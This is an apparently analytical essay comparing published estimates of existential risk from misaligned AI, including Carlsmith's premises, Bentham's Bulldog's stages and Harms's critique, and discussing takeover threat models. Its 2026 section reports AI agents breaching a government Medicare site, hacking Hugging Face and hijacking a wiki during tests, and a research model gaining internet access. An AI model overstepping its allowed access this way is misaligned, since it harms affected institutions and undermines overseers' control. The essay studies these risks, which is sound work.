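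Soares also argues that even a huge warning would change little. He calls Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and bets that it won't lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He says only a handful of academics defend that research, whereas enormous businesses would defend AI.

Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reactions to two much smaller disasters, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He also described a hypothetical near-miss in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and releases a bioweapon that kills 50 million people, and the world stops it only by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He could readily imagine this leading to research bans, intense international coordination, and countries threatening to bomb one another's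 largest computing clusters.

Soares agreed that a vivid near-miss might be enough, but thought a real failure was unlikely to fit that description. So they disagree less about how people would respond to a vivid near-miss than about whether one will happen. They still disagree about how people would respond to less dramatic failures. Covid-19 is weak evidence on that question, because people never agreed that research had caused it. An AI disaster might provoke a stronger response if its cause were obvious, but might be wasted in much the same way if the cause were disputed.

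### A premise of its own

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, advised making warning shots a separate variable. Here is one way to do that, with invented numbers that assume the first three premises are true. There is a 70% chance of a clear, survivable warning. If it comes, there is a 50% chance that people respond well enough to end the danger. If it doesn't come, or if people waste it, the chance of permanent disempowerment is 40%. The total is

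0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26

This is the same 26% that premises 4 and 5 give together, but each of Soares's objections now applies to a separate number. If the chance of a warning is 20% instead of 70%, the total rises to 36%. If it stays at 70% but people respond well to only 10% of warnings, the total rises to about 37%. Making both changes gives only 39%, because people's response to warnings matters less when warnings are rare.

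The blogger Bentham's Bulldog does give society's response its own step, with a 60% chance that near-misses lead to a shutdown. When an argument has no separate step for it, readers can easily count the same reason for optimism twice. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments are competent enough to prevent any AI disaster, and that if they aren't, premise 4 has a probability of 0.9 and premise 5 has a probability of 0.8. The correct total is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. A reader who halves both premises because governments might step in gets 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, which is half the correct figure. The second halving is a mistake because premise 5 assumes that a trillion-dollar failure has already happened, which in this example rules out governments that competent.

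Some of the optimism in premise 5 can still be legitimate, because a trillion-dollar disaster might prompt action from governments that had ignored everything smaller. A reader who separates the response to early warnings from the response to a disaster can include both without counting the same reason for optimism twice.

### What happened in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics during a test run. Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, reports that the agent's task involved research into public spending on medicines. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that the company had no indication of access to personal details. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, some of the files were not public.

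The government didn't learn of the breach until September, so it couldn't respond for about three months. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

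In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). This is the start of a corrective feedback loop, but so far it consists of plans. On incident reporting, the review recommended only that the government "consider" making it mandatory (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026).

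Two other incidents are clearer examples of missing correction. In July, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that others had contained the break-in and alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed. A group of OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, although some employees said they had known for weeks. Outsiders can't learn from incidents that a company doesn't disclose. OpenAI has since become more open, and had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

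OpenAI's training pauses come closest to correction in Carlsmith's sense. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The company noticed a failure, stopped work and changed how it trains models. But the pauses were voluntary and brief, and nothing obliged its competitors to do the same.

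Governments can also take a leading AI model off the market quickly. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The episode isn't a clear case of correction, because export controls can serve purposes unrelated to misaligned AI.

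The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development (discussed in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, 2026). The bill shows that some politicians want correction, but Congress has not passed it, and it will not stop any AI system unless it becomes law.

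### Why small incidents are weak evidence about large ones

Even a society that would respond well to a near-catastrophe might not do much about a leak of aggregate statistics. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 50% that society would respond well to a near-catastrophe. Suppose also that a society of that kind would respond forcefully to a minor breach 30% of the time, and any other society 20% of the time. Seeing a weak response lowers the credence only to

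(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.47

A forceful response would raise it only to 60%.

Success with small incidents is also weak evidence that society could handle large ones, because the problem gets harder as the systems get stronger. OpenAI could halt its own training because it still controlled the computers, but it might not be able to halt a system that had copied itself elsewhere and was hiding. None of the incidents of 2026 came near a trillion dollars of damage, so they can't settle whether Soares or Carlsmith is right about a disaster of that size.

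The delays are more informative, because a company that overlooks a break-in for a week could also overlook the early stages of something worse. A larger failure might be easier to spot, but a more capable system would also be better at hiding it. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 80% in three months, roughly the time between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's report to the government. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that new Australian laws may require companies to report breaches, starting in 2027. By then, at the same rate, task length would have more than tripled since June.

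## How do other published decompositions differ?

Carlsmith's six premises describe what has to go wrong. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog starts from what could go right. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he reviews the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025 and lists five developments that could each prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. Each probability assumes that the earlier developments on the list have not happened:

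1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents (10%).
2. Roughly today's training methods make the agents safe enough (70%).
3. More sophisticated methods make them safe enough (70%).
4. AI systems cause near-misses, and people shut them down (60%).
5. The AI systems turn out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

A takeover requires all five to fail, so its probability is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

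Bentham's Bulldog calls himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he still finds a 2.6% risk appalling. He thinks you are much more likely to die from AI than in a car accident.

He originally put the last development at 30%, because he believed advanced models could run only in a data centre. He lowered it to 20% after learning that such models might soon run on an ordinary PC. That correction raised the total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

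### Harms's objections to the stages

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which was online by February 2026. Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy, but the reply's most useful objections are to particular stages.

One objection is that stages 2 and 3 count the same evidence twice. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for trusting better methods in stage 3 include steering a system's drives with reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. He had already relied on both in stage 2, and stage 3 assumes that they failed. Harms suggests merging the two stages into one, with a 91% chance that alignment works (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). This doesn't change the product, but it makes the optimism easier to see. Someone who would say 80% if asked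 about alignment only once would get a total of 5.8%.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the failure of stage 2 could matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, stages 2 and 3 each have a 95% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 45% chance. Stage 2 then has a 70% chance of success overall, as in the review. But if stage 2 fails, we are probably in the hard world, and stage 3's chance of success drops to about 49%. Using that figure instead of 70% raises the total from 2.6% to 4.4%. Bentham's Bulldog says he conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. If so, his 70% for stage 3 already includes a drop of this kind, and he must have thought better methods were very promising to begin with.

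Harms later corrected one misreading. Bentham's Bulldog had written that "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly) would probably be enough in stage 2. Harms attacked that particular technique, but later confirmed with Bentham's Bulldog that Bentham's Bulldog had meant ordinary alignment methods in general. The correction weakens Harms's case against stage 2 but strengthens the point about double counting, because the more methods stage 2 covers, the fewer are left for stage 3.

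Harms also thinks that 60% for stage 4 is far too high. The AI has to be strong enough that stage 1 has already failed, yet weak enough for people to catch and defeat it. Harms lists five requirements. The AI must be scary, and people must notice that it is dangerous, unite against it, defeat it and then ban a technology that already exists. Quoting Bentham's Bulldog's own arithmetic, Harms points out that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three. Harms expects governments to respond to something like an AI-made bioweapon by closing civilian projects and racing one another with state-run ones.

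The review's partial answer is that the AI systems that make clumsy attempts would be predecessors of the one that could win. Harms's multiplication also has the weakness that Harms finds in the review, because once people have noticed a dangerous AI and united against it, their chance of winning might be well above 80%. Still, replacing 60% with one in three raises the total to 4.4%, and combining this with the lower figure for stage 3 raises it to 7.4%. These are large relative increases, but the total remains far below the near-certainty defended in the book.

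Harms would prefer two stages: we might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning shot, and if we build it, things might be fine. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk given superintelligence below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog puts that conditional risk at 2.9%.

### What the five stages leave out

The 2.6% would be an upper bound on the risk from AI only if each of the five developments guaranteed survival, and Harms gives several reasons they don't. The owners of a perfectly obedient AI could use it to do something terrible. People could gradually lose influence or have to give up their humanity to keep up with machines. A single rogue system might hold everyone hostage with a weapon even if nearly all the others were aligned. Harms also warns against assuming that this list of dangers is complete.

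Stage 2 leaves out the risk from a rogue system only if "aligned by default" means that most systems are safe. In that case, the stage can succeed and a rogue system can still cause a catastrophe. If the phrase means that no system poses an existential threat, the stage already covers rogue systems, but 70% is then a much bolder estimate.

Bentham's Bulldog says misuse is the most important omission from his five-stage estimate. He gives about an 8% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI in the near future. If the two risks don't overlap, his total for AI is about 10.6%, roughly four times his five-stage estimate.

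### Estimates with other structures

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was one in six. According to *Critical Review of The Precipice*, he put the chance of one caused by unaligned AI at about one in ten. Ord started from roughly even odds that someone would develop, within the century, AI agents that could outperform people at almost every task. If an AI catastrophe requires such agents, his estimates imply about a one in five chance of catastrophe if they are developed. Ord described his estimates as rough orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* warned that people might still anchor on them too strongly.

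Ord now seems to consider his first step more likely. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of science. If this implies a 90% chance within the century and he still gives the second step one in five, his total would rise from 10% to 18%, although he may have changed his mind about that step too.

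Christiano added probabilities together instead of multiplying them. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the figures he published in 2023. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This is the sum of three parts:

- AI takes over: 22%. In 15 of these points, the systems that take over are ones that humans built. In the other 7, they are ones that AI built later.
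- Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism: 9%.
- Humanity ruins its prospects in some other way during rapid technological change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia: 15%.

The parts don't overlap, so the sum is exact. The last part covers any routes the others leave out, so the total includes them. This catch-all is hard to estimate or argue about, though, because nobody knows quite what is in it.

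Hilton (2022), in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, put the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI within a hundred years, whether by accident or through deliberate actions, at around 10%. This was 80,000 Hours' overall guess, based on other people's estimates. In a later version of the profile, Hilton gave a personal guess of about 1% and reported that staff members' answers ranged from 1% to 55%, with a median of 15%. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, explains that a new profile focused on power-seeking has replaced the old one. The new profile makes five claims but gives no overall probability of its own.

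Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a single conditional claim, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in the post *IABIED Book Review*). Harms stresses that they do not treat it as certain that someone will build one, since MIRI's main hope is that governments will ban the technology long enough for alignment research to catch up.

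### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Premises and numbers | Time horizon | Bad outcome | Misuse included? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | AI that beats people at almost everything (about 1 in 2), then catastrophe (implied 1 in 5) | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Unclear | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Six premises: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | By 2070 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking | No | 5%, later above 10% |
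| Hilton, 2022 | One overall guess | Next 100 years | Any existential catastrophe caused by AI | Yes | 10%, later 1% |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% + 9% + 15% | Ten years after powerful AI | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Yes | 46% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Five claims without numbers | None | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | No | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | One conditional claim | None | Human extinction | Not in the main argument | Near certainty, if anyone builds it |
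| Bentham's Bulldog, 2025–26 | Five ways to survive: 10%, 70%, 70%, 60%, 20% | None | Misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers everyone | No, a separate 8% | 2.6% |

The totals range from 1% to near certainty, but they are probabilities of different events. Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that stage 1 covered any time up to the very distant future. His probability of a takeover by 2070 is therefore at most 2.6%, and might be much lower, whereas Carlsmith's 5% covers only the years up to 2070. Christiano's ten-year period begins when powerful AI arrives, whenever that is.

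The choice of outcome matters just as much. Christiano's 46% falls to 20% if the question is whether most people die within the ten years, and only 11 of those 20 points come from an AI takeover. A commenter on the post about his model argued that his category of irreversible failure could include outcomes that are not existential catastrophes. For example, a thousand-year dictatorship kept in power by AI would be horrific, but it might then fall and leave humanity with a good long-run future.

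Lists of people's estimates usually drop these details. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed Christiano at 10–20%, and his 46% followed a few weeks later. The higher figure does not necessarily mean he became more worried. His more detailed figures include a 15% chance that systems built by humans take over, and the earlier range may have answered only that narrower question. The 2025 profile by 80,000 Hours likewise cites one group of superforecasters who gave 1% to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and another who gave 0.38% to human extinction from AI by 2100. The second estimate may be lower despite its later date because extinction is a narrower outcome, though the two groups may also have disagreed.

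Estimates also differ in how much effort to prevent a disaster they assume. Christiano's figures assume people do their best. He has said that with no effort to avoid a takeover, his 15% probability of a takeover by systems that humans build would be more like 50%.

Both authors who estimate the risk from misuse and other routes outside the standard story make it a large part of the total. Bentham's Bulldog gives these routes 8%, against 2.6% for misaligned AI. Christiano gives them 24%, against 22% for a takeover, although some of his 24% may have little to do with AI itself. For people with views like these, a product of premises about misaligned AI may be a reasonable lower bound on the total risk, but it is less than half of that total.

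### Converting two estimates to a common basis

As published, Christiano's 46% is about nine times Carlsmith's 5%. We can compare them by converting both to the probability that AI systems take control from people, given that someone builds advanced AI.

Christiano's answer is the 22% for a takeover. He thinks that nearly all of this risk falls within ten years of building powerful AI, so the ten-year limit makes little difference. Carlsmith's first five premises describe a permanent takeover, and they multiply to 5.4%. Dividing by his 65% for premise 1 gives the probability of a takeover in the futures where advanced AI is feasible:

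0.054 / 0.65 ≈ 0.083

The gap is now 22% against 8.3%, or less than threefold, and it is probably smaller than it looks. Carlsmith's bar for advanced AI is lower than Christiano's, so some of the systems Carlsmith has in mind would be easier to stop. His estimate also excludes any takeover after 2070, even if the AI arrived in 2065. In 2022 he revised his estimate to more than 10%, which would put his conditional figure above 10% whatever probability he now gives premise 1.

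Putting estimates on a common basis can also widen the gap between them. Ord's 10% is about four times Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%, but given that someone builds the AI, the figures are 20% and 2.9%, a sevenfold difference. The first comparison understates their disagreement about how dangerous the AI would be, because Bentham's Bulldog was far more confident than Ord that it would be built. Applying Ord's hundred-year limit to Bentham's Bulldog's estimate would lower his probability of a takeover or leave it unchanged.

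Yudkowsky and Soares assume that developers use only current methods and nobody stops them. Under those assumptions, stages 3 and 4 drop out of Bentham's Bulldog's list, leaving 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. He therefore disagrees with the book much less than "2.6% against near certainty" suggests, and most of the remaining disagreement is about stage 2, whether ordinary training produces systems that are safe enough.

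Carlsmith's reviewers all estimated the probability of the same outcome by the same date, but their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, according to 80,000 Hours.

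## How short can the argument be made?

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on one conditional claim where Carlsmith uses six premises, and neither number is logically better. Anyone can merge two consecutive premises into one without changing the overall probability, as long as the new premise's probability is the product of the old ones. But people may find the merged premise easier or harder to judge, and they may overlook something that the separate premises would have made them consider.

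### Carlsmith's three premises

Carlsmith worried that a six-step list might pull his estimate down just because it was long, so he also wrote a shorter one. By 2070, with each probability again conditional on the earlier premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
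3. Deployed systems of the dangerous kind disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%, while Soares's numbers for the same three premises give 77%.

The middle premise also appears in the six-premise version, where Carlsmith gave it 40%. He lowered it because the longer version has already assumed strong incentives to build APS systems by that point, and this one hasn't. Without those incentives, he expects fewer misaligned systems to look attractive enough to deploy. His figures imply how much difference this makes. He put the chance of strong incentives at 80%, so if x is the probability of the middle premise without them,

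0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × x = 0.35

which gives x = 0.15. The 35% is therefore an average over two quite different kinds of future, and a reader who sees only the short list would not know that.

The 20% combines more questions: whether anyone deploys the dangerous systems, whether people stop them, and whether the resulting loss of control is an existential catastrophe. Two people could agree on 20% for opposite reasons. One might be sure that companies will deploy the systems but think society has an 80% chance of recovering, while the other might think deployment unlikely but recovery impossible. They would want to fund very different precautions.

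The short version should also give a slightly higher total than the long one, because it has fewer conditions, and all three are true whenever all six premises are. But the six multiply to 5.1% and the three to 4.6%. To be consistent, Carlsmith would have to raise the 20% to at least 22.6%. He says differences this small are noise, so the inconsistency hardly affects his estimate of the risk, but it shows how hard it is to judge several conditions at once, even for someone who has just thought about each of them.

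Carlsmith discusses whether the list could be shorter still in his replies to Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks the argument has at least two stages, since AI has to arrive and everyone has to die as a result. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use two. But Carlsmith is inclined to treat three as the minimum, because he thinks reasonable people can have largely unrelated doubts about whether AI will arrive by 2070, whether alignment is a real problem, and whether people will fail to solve it.

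He also suggests a different kind of two-step version. The first step is to estimate how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) is by 2070. The second is to estimate how likely Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are to be right that, if AGI arrives by then, the chance of doom is above some high figure. Suppose someone gives MIRI a 30% chance of being right that the risk is 90%, and thinks the risk is 5% if MIRI is wrong. Given AGI by 2070, the risk is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 31%. This version might suit a reader who can judge people better than technical claims. But it replaces the other questions about AI with one about MIRI's reliability, so it is hard to see how a new experiment on, say, reward-seeking should change the answer.

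### The second species argument

In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith gives what he considers the most succinct argument for AI risk. It has one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the problem.

The name "second species argument" comes from Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo argues that humans have more control over the world than any other species because our intelligence lets us coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually be better than people at the tasks that maintain this control, and if they don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Stuart Russell calls a similar worry the gorilla problem. In a passage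 quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, he defines it as the problem of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell's version needs no premises because it is a question. Ngo expanded the second species argument into four steps because the short version relied on vague concepts and intuitions.

To see how much Carlsmith's two sentences leave out, we can replace "That's scary" with the conclusion that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The stated premise becomes: if people build AGIs, the AGIs will together be more powerful than humans. A valid argument also needs these premises:

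1. People will build AGIs.
2. If there are AGIs more powerful than humans, some of them will have aims that conflict with human control of the future.
3. If some AGIs have such aims, those AGIs will be more powerful than humans and any AGIs on the human side combined.
4. If they are, they will take control before anyone corrects the problem.
5. If they take control, humans will never get it back.
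6. If humans lose control for good in this way, the loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

That makes six unstated premises and seven in all, one more than in Carlsmith's long version. A reader who finds all seven convincing, giving each a probability of 90% conditional on the earlier ones, should put the probability of catastrophe by this route at only about 48%.

The comparison with other species gives no support to premise 1. It gives some support to premise 5, because no other species has taken control back from humans. Bostrom, also quoted by AI Impacts, asks why the chimpanzees haven't flicked humanity's off switch, and answers that people anticipate threats and plan around them, which a superintelligence could also do.

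One of Carlsmith's two main objections to the comparison is that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't always bring control, which is a reason to doubt the stated premise. AI Impacts makes the same point about elephants and moths, and adds that humans may dominate because they store and share knowledge, not because individual humans are clever. Carlsmith notes that an uneducated person without help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

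This objection is less reassuring about AI than it first seems, because developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so the systems don't have to build up a culture from nothing. Carlsmith also points out that artificial agents could form groups and use technology. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list published on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly accommodates the objection by attributing human dominance to both cognitive and coordination abilities. That makes the claim about humans more plausible, but the argument then requires AI to exceed us in coordination as well as intelligence.

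Carlsmith thinks his other objection is more important. Chimpanzees did nothing on purpose to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. This is a reason to doubt premise 2, because gorillas had no say in what humans would want, and their fate tells us little about machines whose makers are trying to give them acceptable aims. Carlsmith says that whether the makers will have enough control is a separate question. It is close to premise 3 of his long version, a step that the second species argument skips. He gave that premise 40%, and gave none of the other five a lower probability.

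### One conditional

Yudkowsky and Soares put their thesis in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The full statement of it, which Lawfare quotes in its review, applies only to AI built with current techniques and something like the present understanding of AI.

The conditional can be true even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, just as "if anyone drinks this, they will die" can be true of a bottle nobody opens. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but gives a 10% chance that anyone will build it this century, puts the risk this century at 9.5%. Harms identifies a separate thesis in the book, that humanity could plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and notes that the authors call only the title claim "an easy call".

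Reviewers don't always separate the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone from the claim that someone will build it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as believing that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence. But they want governments to ban the technology, and they write that the situation "is not hopeless", in a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts the claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but bets that the current projects will produce systems that are superintelligent only in some respects.

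The title's probability also depends on what "if" means. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone builds superintelligence and a 50% chance of survival if they do. Read as a conditional of elementary logic, the title has a probability of 95%, even though this person thinks superintelligence would have only a 50% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly mean something stronger, so the relevant number is the probability that everyone dies given that someone builds it, which here is 50%.

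The conditional can also be true even if a reader shouldn't be confident in it. If a coin under a cup has landed heads, "it landed heads" is true, but someone who hasn't looked should give it 50%. Harms says the book argues that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. The authors are pessimistic because they have spent many years looking for solutions without finding any. Harms thinks a non-expert makes a mistake by becoming as pessimistic as the authors after reading one short introductory book.

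Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true* (the letters stand for the book's title), treats as separate questions whether the book's arguments are sound, whether its title is true, and whether governments should shut down AI development. The title could be true even if most of the arguments were bad, and a risk far short of certainty could justify a shutdown. Both points are right, but a reader who believed the title only because of those arguments should become less confident after rejecting them.

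The single conditional hides premises of its own. The Argument finds three that the book argues for at length:

- A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
- It would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
- All existing plans to prevent this are doomed.

The review finds two more premises that the book relies on but barely defends. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. This last premise supports an immediate ban, but the claim in the book's title needs only the other four. To reach 95% confidence in that claim from these premises, someone would need to average nearly 99% on each of the four, conditional on the ones before it.

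According to the review, most intelligent disagreement with the book is about the premise on long-term goals. Critics are mostly imagining a much better ChatGPT, not people outwitting a hostile superintelligence. Someone could make this premise true by definition, by calling a system a superintelligence only if it pursues long-term goals. The title would then be easier to defend, but it would no longer apply to the better ChatGPT, and the claim that companies are about to build "it" would need more support. Reason accuses the book of a similar move with the word "intelligence".

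Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book's online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*, that they wrote the book to cover the entire core argument. The reviewer for *The Argument* complains of having to reconstruct half of the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for doom, but that it relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. A one-sentence thesis can make such disputes harder to resolve, because critics and defenders may fill in different missing steps.

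### How many steps should there be?

A long version of the argument shows what has to happen, but anyone can make it longer by adding steps that don't correspond to any real uncertainty. A short version leaves less room for such steps, and it lets people judge the argument as a whole.

Harms gives an example of how splitting the argument into many steps can make the risk look too high. Suppose that to survive the next hundred years of superintelligence, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing particular about 2093 might feel that a 99% chance of surviving it sounds reasonable. If they gave every year 99%, the chance of catastrophe over the century would be 63%. If they divided the century into months instead and still gave each one 99%, catastrophe would be practically certain. To match the yearly figures, they would have to give each month about 99.92%,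 and few people's intuitions are that precise.

Carlsmith also worried about the conditions that short lists hide. He thought it might be valuable to expose them by expanding his six premises into many more, but he didn't try it.

In his replies to Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith argues that an argument has a "true conjunctiveness", the degree to which it really depends on several things all happening, and that a good formulation captures exactly that much. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. This really is a conjunction, so the right way to judge it is to estimate the probability of each part and multiply. Somebody who judged the story as a whole might give it a one-in-a-million chance, even though the lottery win alone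 could be less likely than that.

Even here the parts may not be independent. Carlsmith says that if you did win the lottery just before New Year's Day, you should suspect that whoever made the prediction has some strange foresight, and take the part about sharks more seriously. A more ordinary case is a chief executive's detailed plan for a company. The chief executive chose the steps and can push for each one, so the success of the early steps makes the later ones more likely.

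When a common cause links several premises, Carlsmith recommends making that cause a premise. His example is Donald Trump's first presidential nomination. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, a forecaster should have asked how likely it was that he was a very effective campaigner, then added the chance that he would win the nomination without being one. For AI, the possible common causes he suggests include a fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence in society's response, and Yudkowsky being right about most things.

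Carlsmith admits that finding the right divisions takes "discriminating taste", so his idea doesn't settle disagreements between people with different tastes. A partial test for a proposed extra step is to assume that all the earlier steps have happened and look for a specific reason why this one might still fail. In Harms's example, it is hard to think of a reason why humanity would survive until the end of 2092 and then die in 2093 in particular. In Carlsmith's argument, it is easy to think of reasons why people might build APS systems and still find them easy to align, or lose a trillion dollars to misaligned AI and still regain control.

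## Which premises do people disagree about most?

Carlsmith's list is the best place to see which premises people disagree about most, because two groups have put their own probabilities on all six. One group is twelve reviewers whom Open Philanthropy invited, and the other is a panel of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

### The twelve invited reviewers

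Open Philanthropy sent each reviewer the report and a questionnaire asking for objections to each step and for rough subjective probabilities, preferably instead of words like "plausible" or "unlikely". Reviewers could ask Carlsmith questions while they read, and he saw their answers to the questionnaire. They included people who work on AI risk, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, and philosophers, such as Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. The reviewers were invited, so their answers are not a survey of any profession.

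Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column is the reviewer's overall probability of catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Safe systems much harder | 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 5. Permanent disempowerment | 6. Existential catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | 95% (premises 4–6 together) | over 77% |
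| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
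| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

Soares merged some of the premises, and the second anonymous reviewer may have misread premise 6. Most of the overall figures are close to the product of the premise probabilities in the same row, but Kokotajlo's overall figure of 65% is well above the product, 44%.

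Soares's total is almost four million times Thorstad's. Most of the gap between Thorstad and the other reviewers comes from two answers, 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. The other reviewers also disagree with each other, with answers ranging from 15% to 95% for premise 3 and from 10% to 95% for premise 4.

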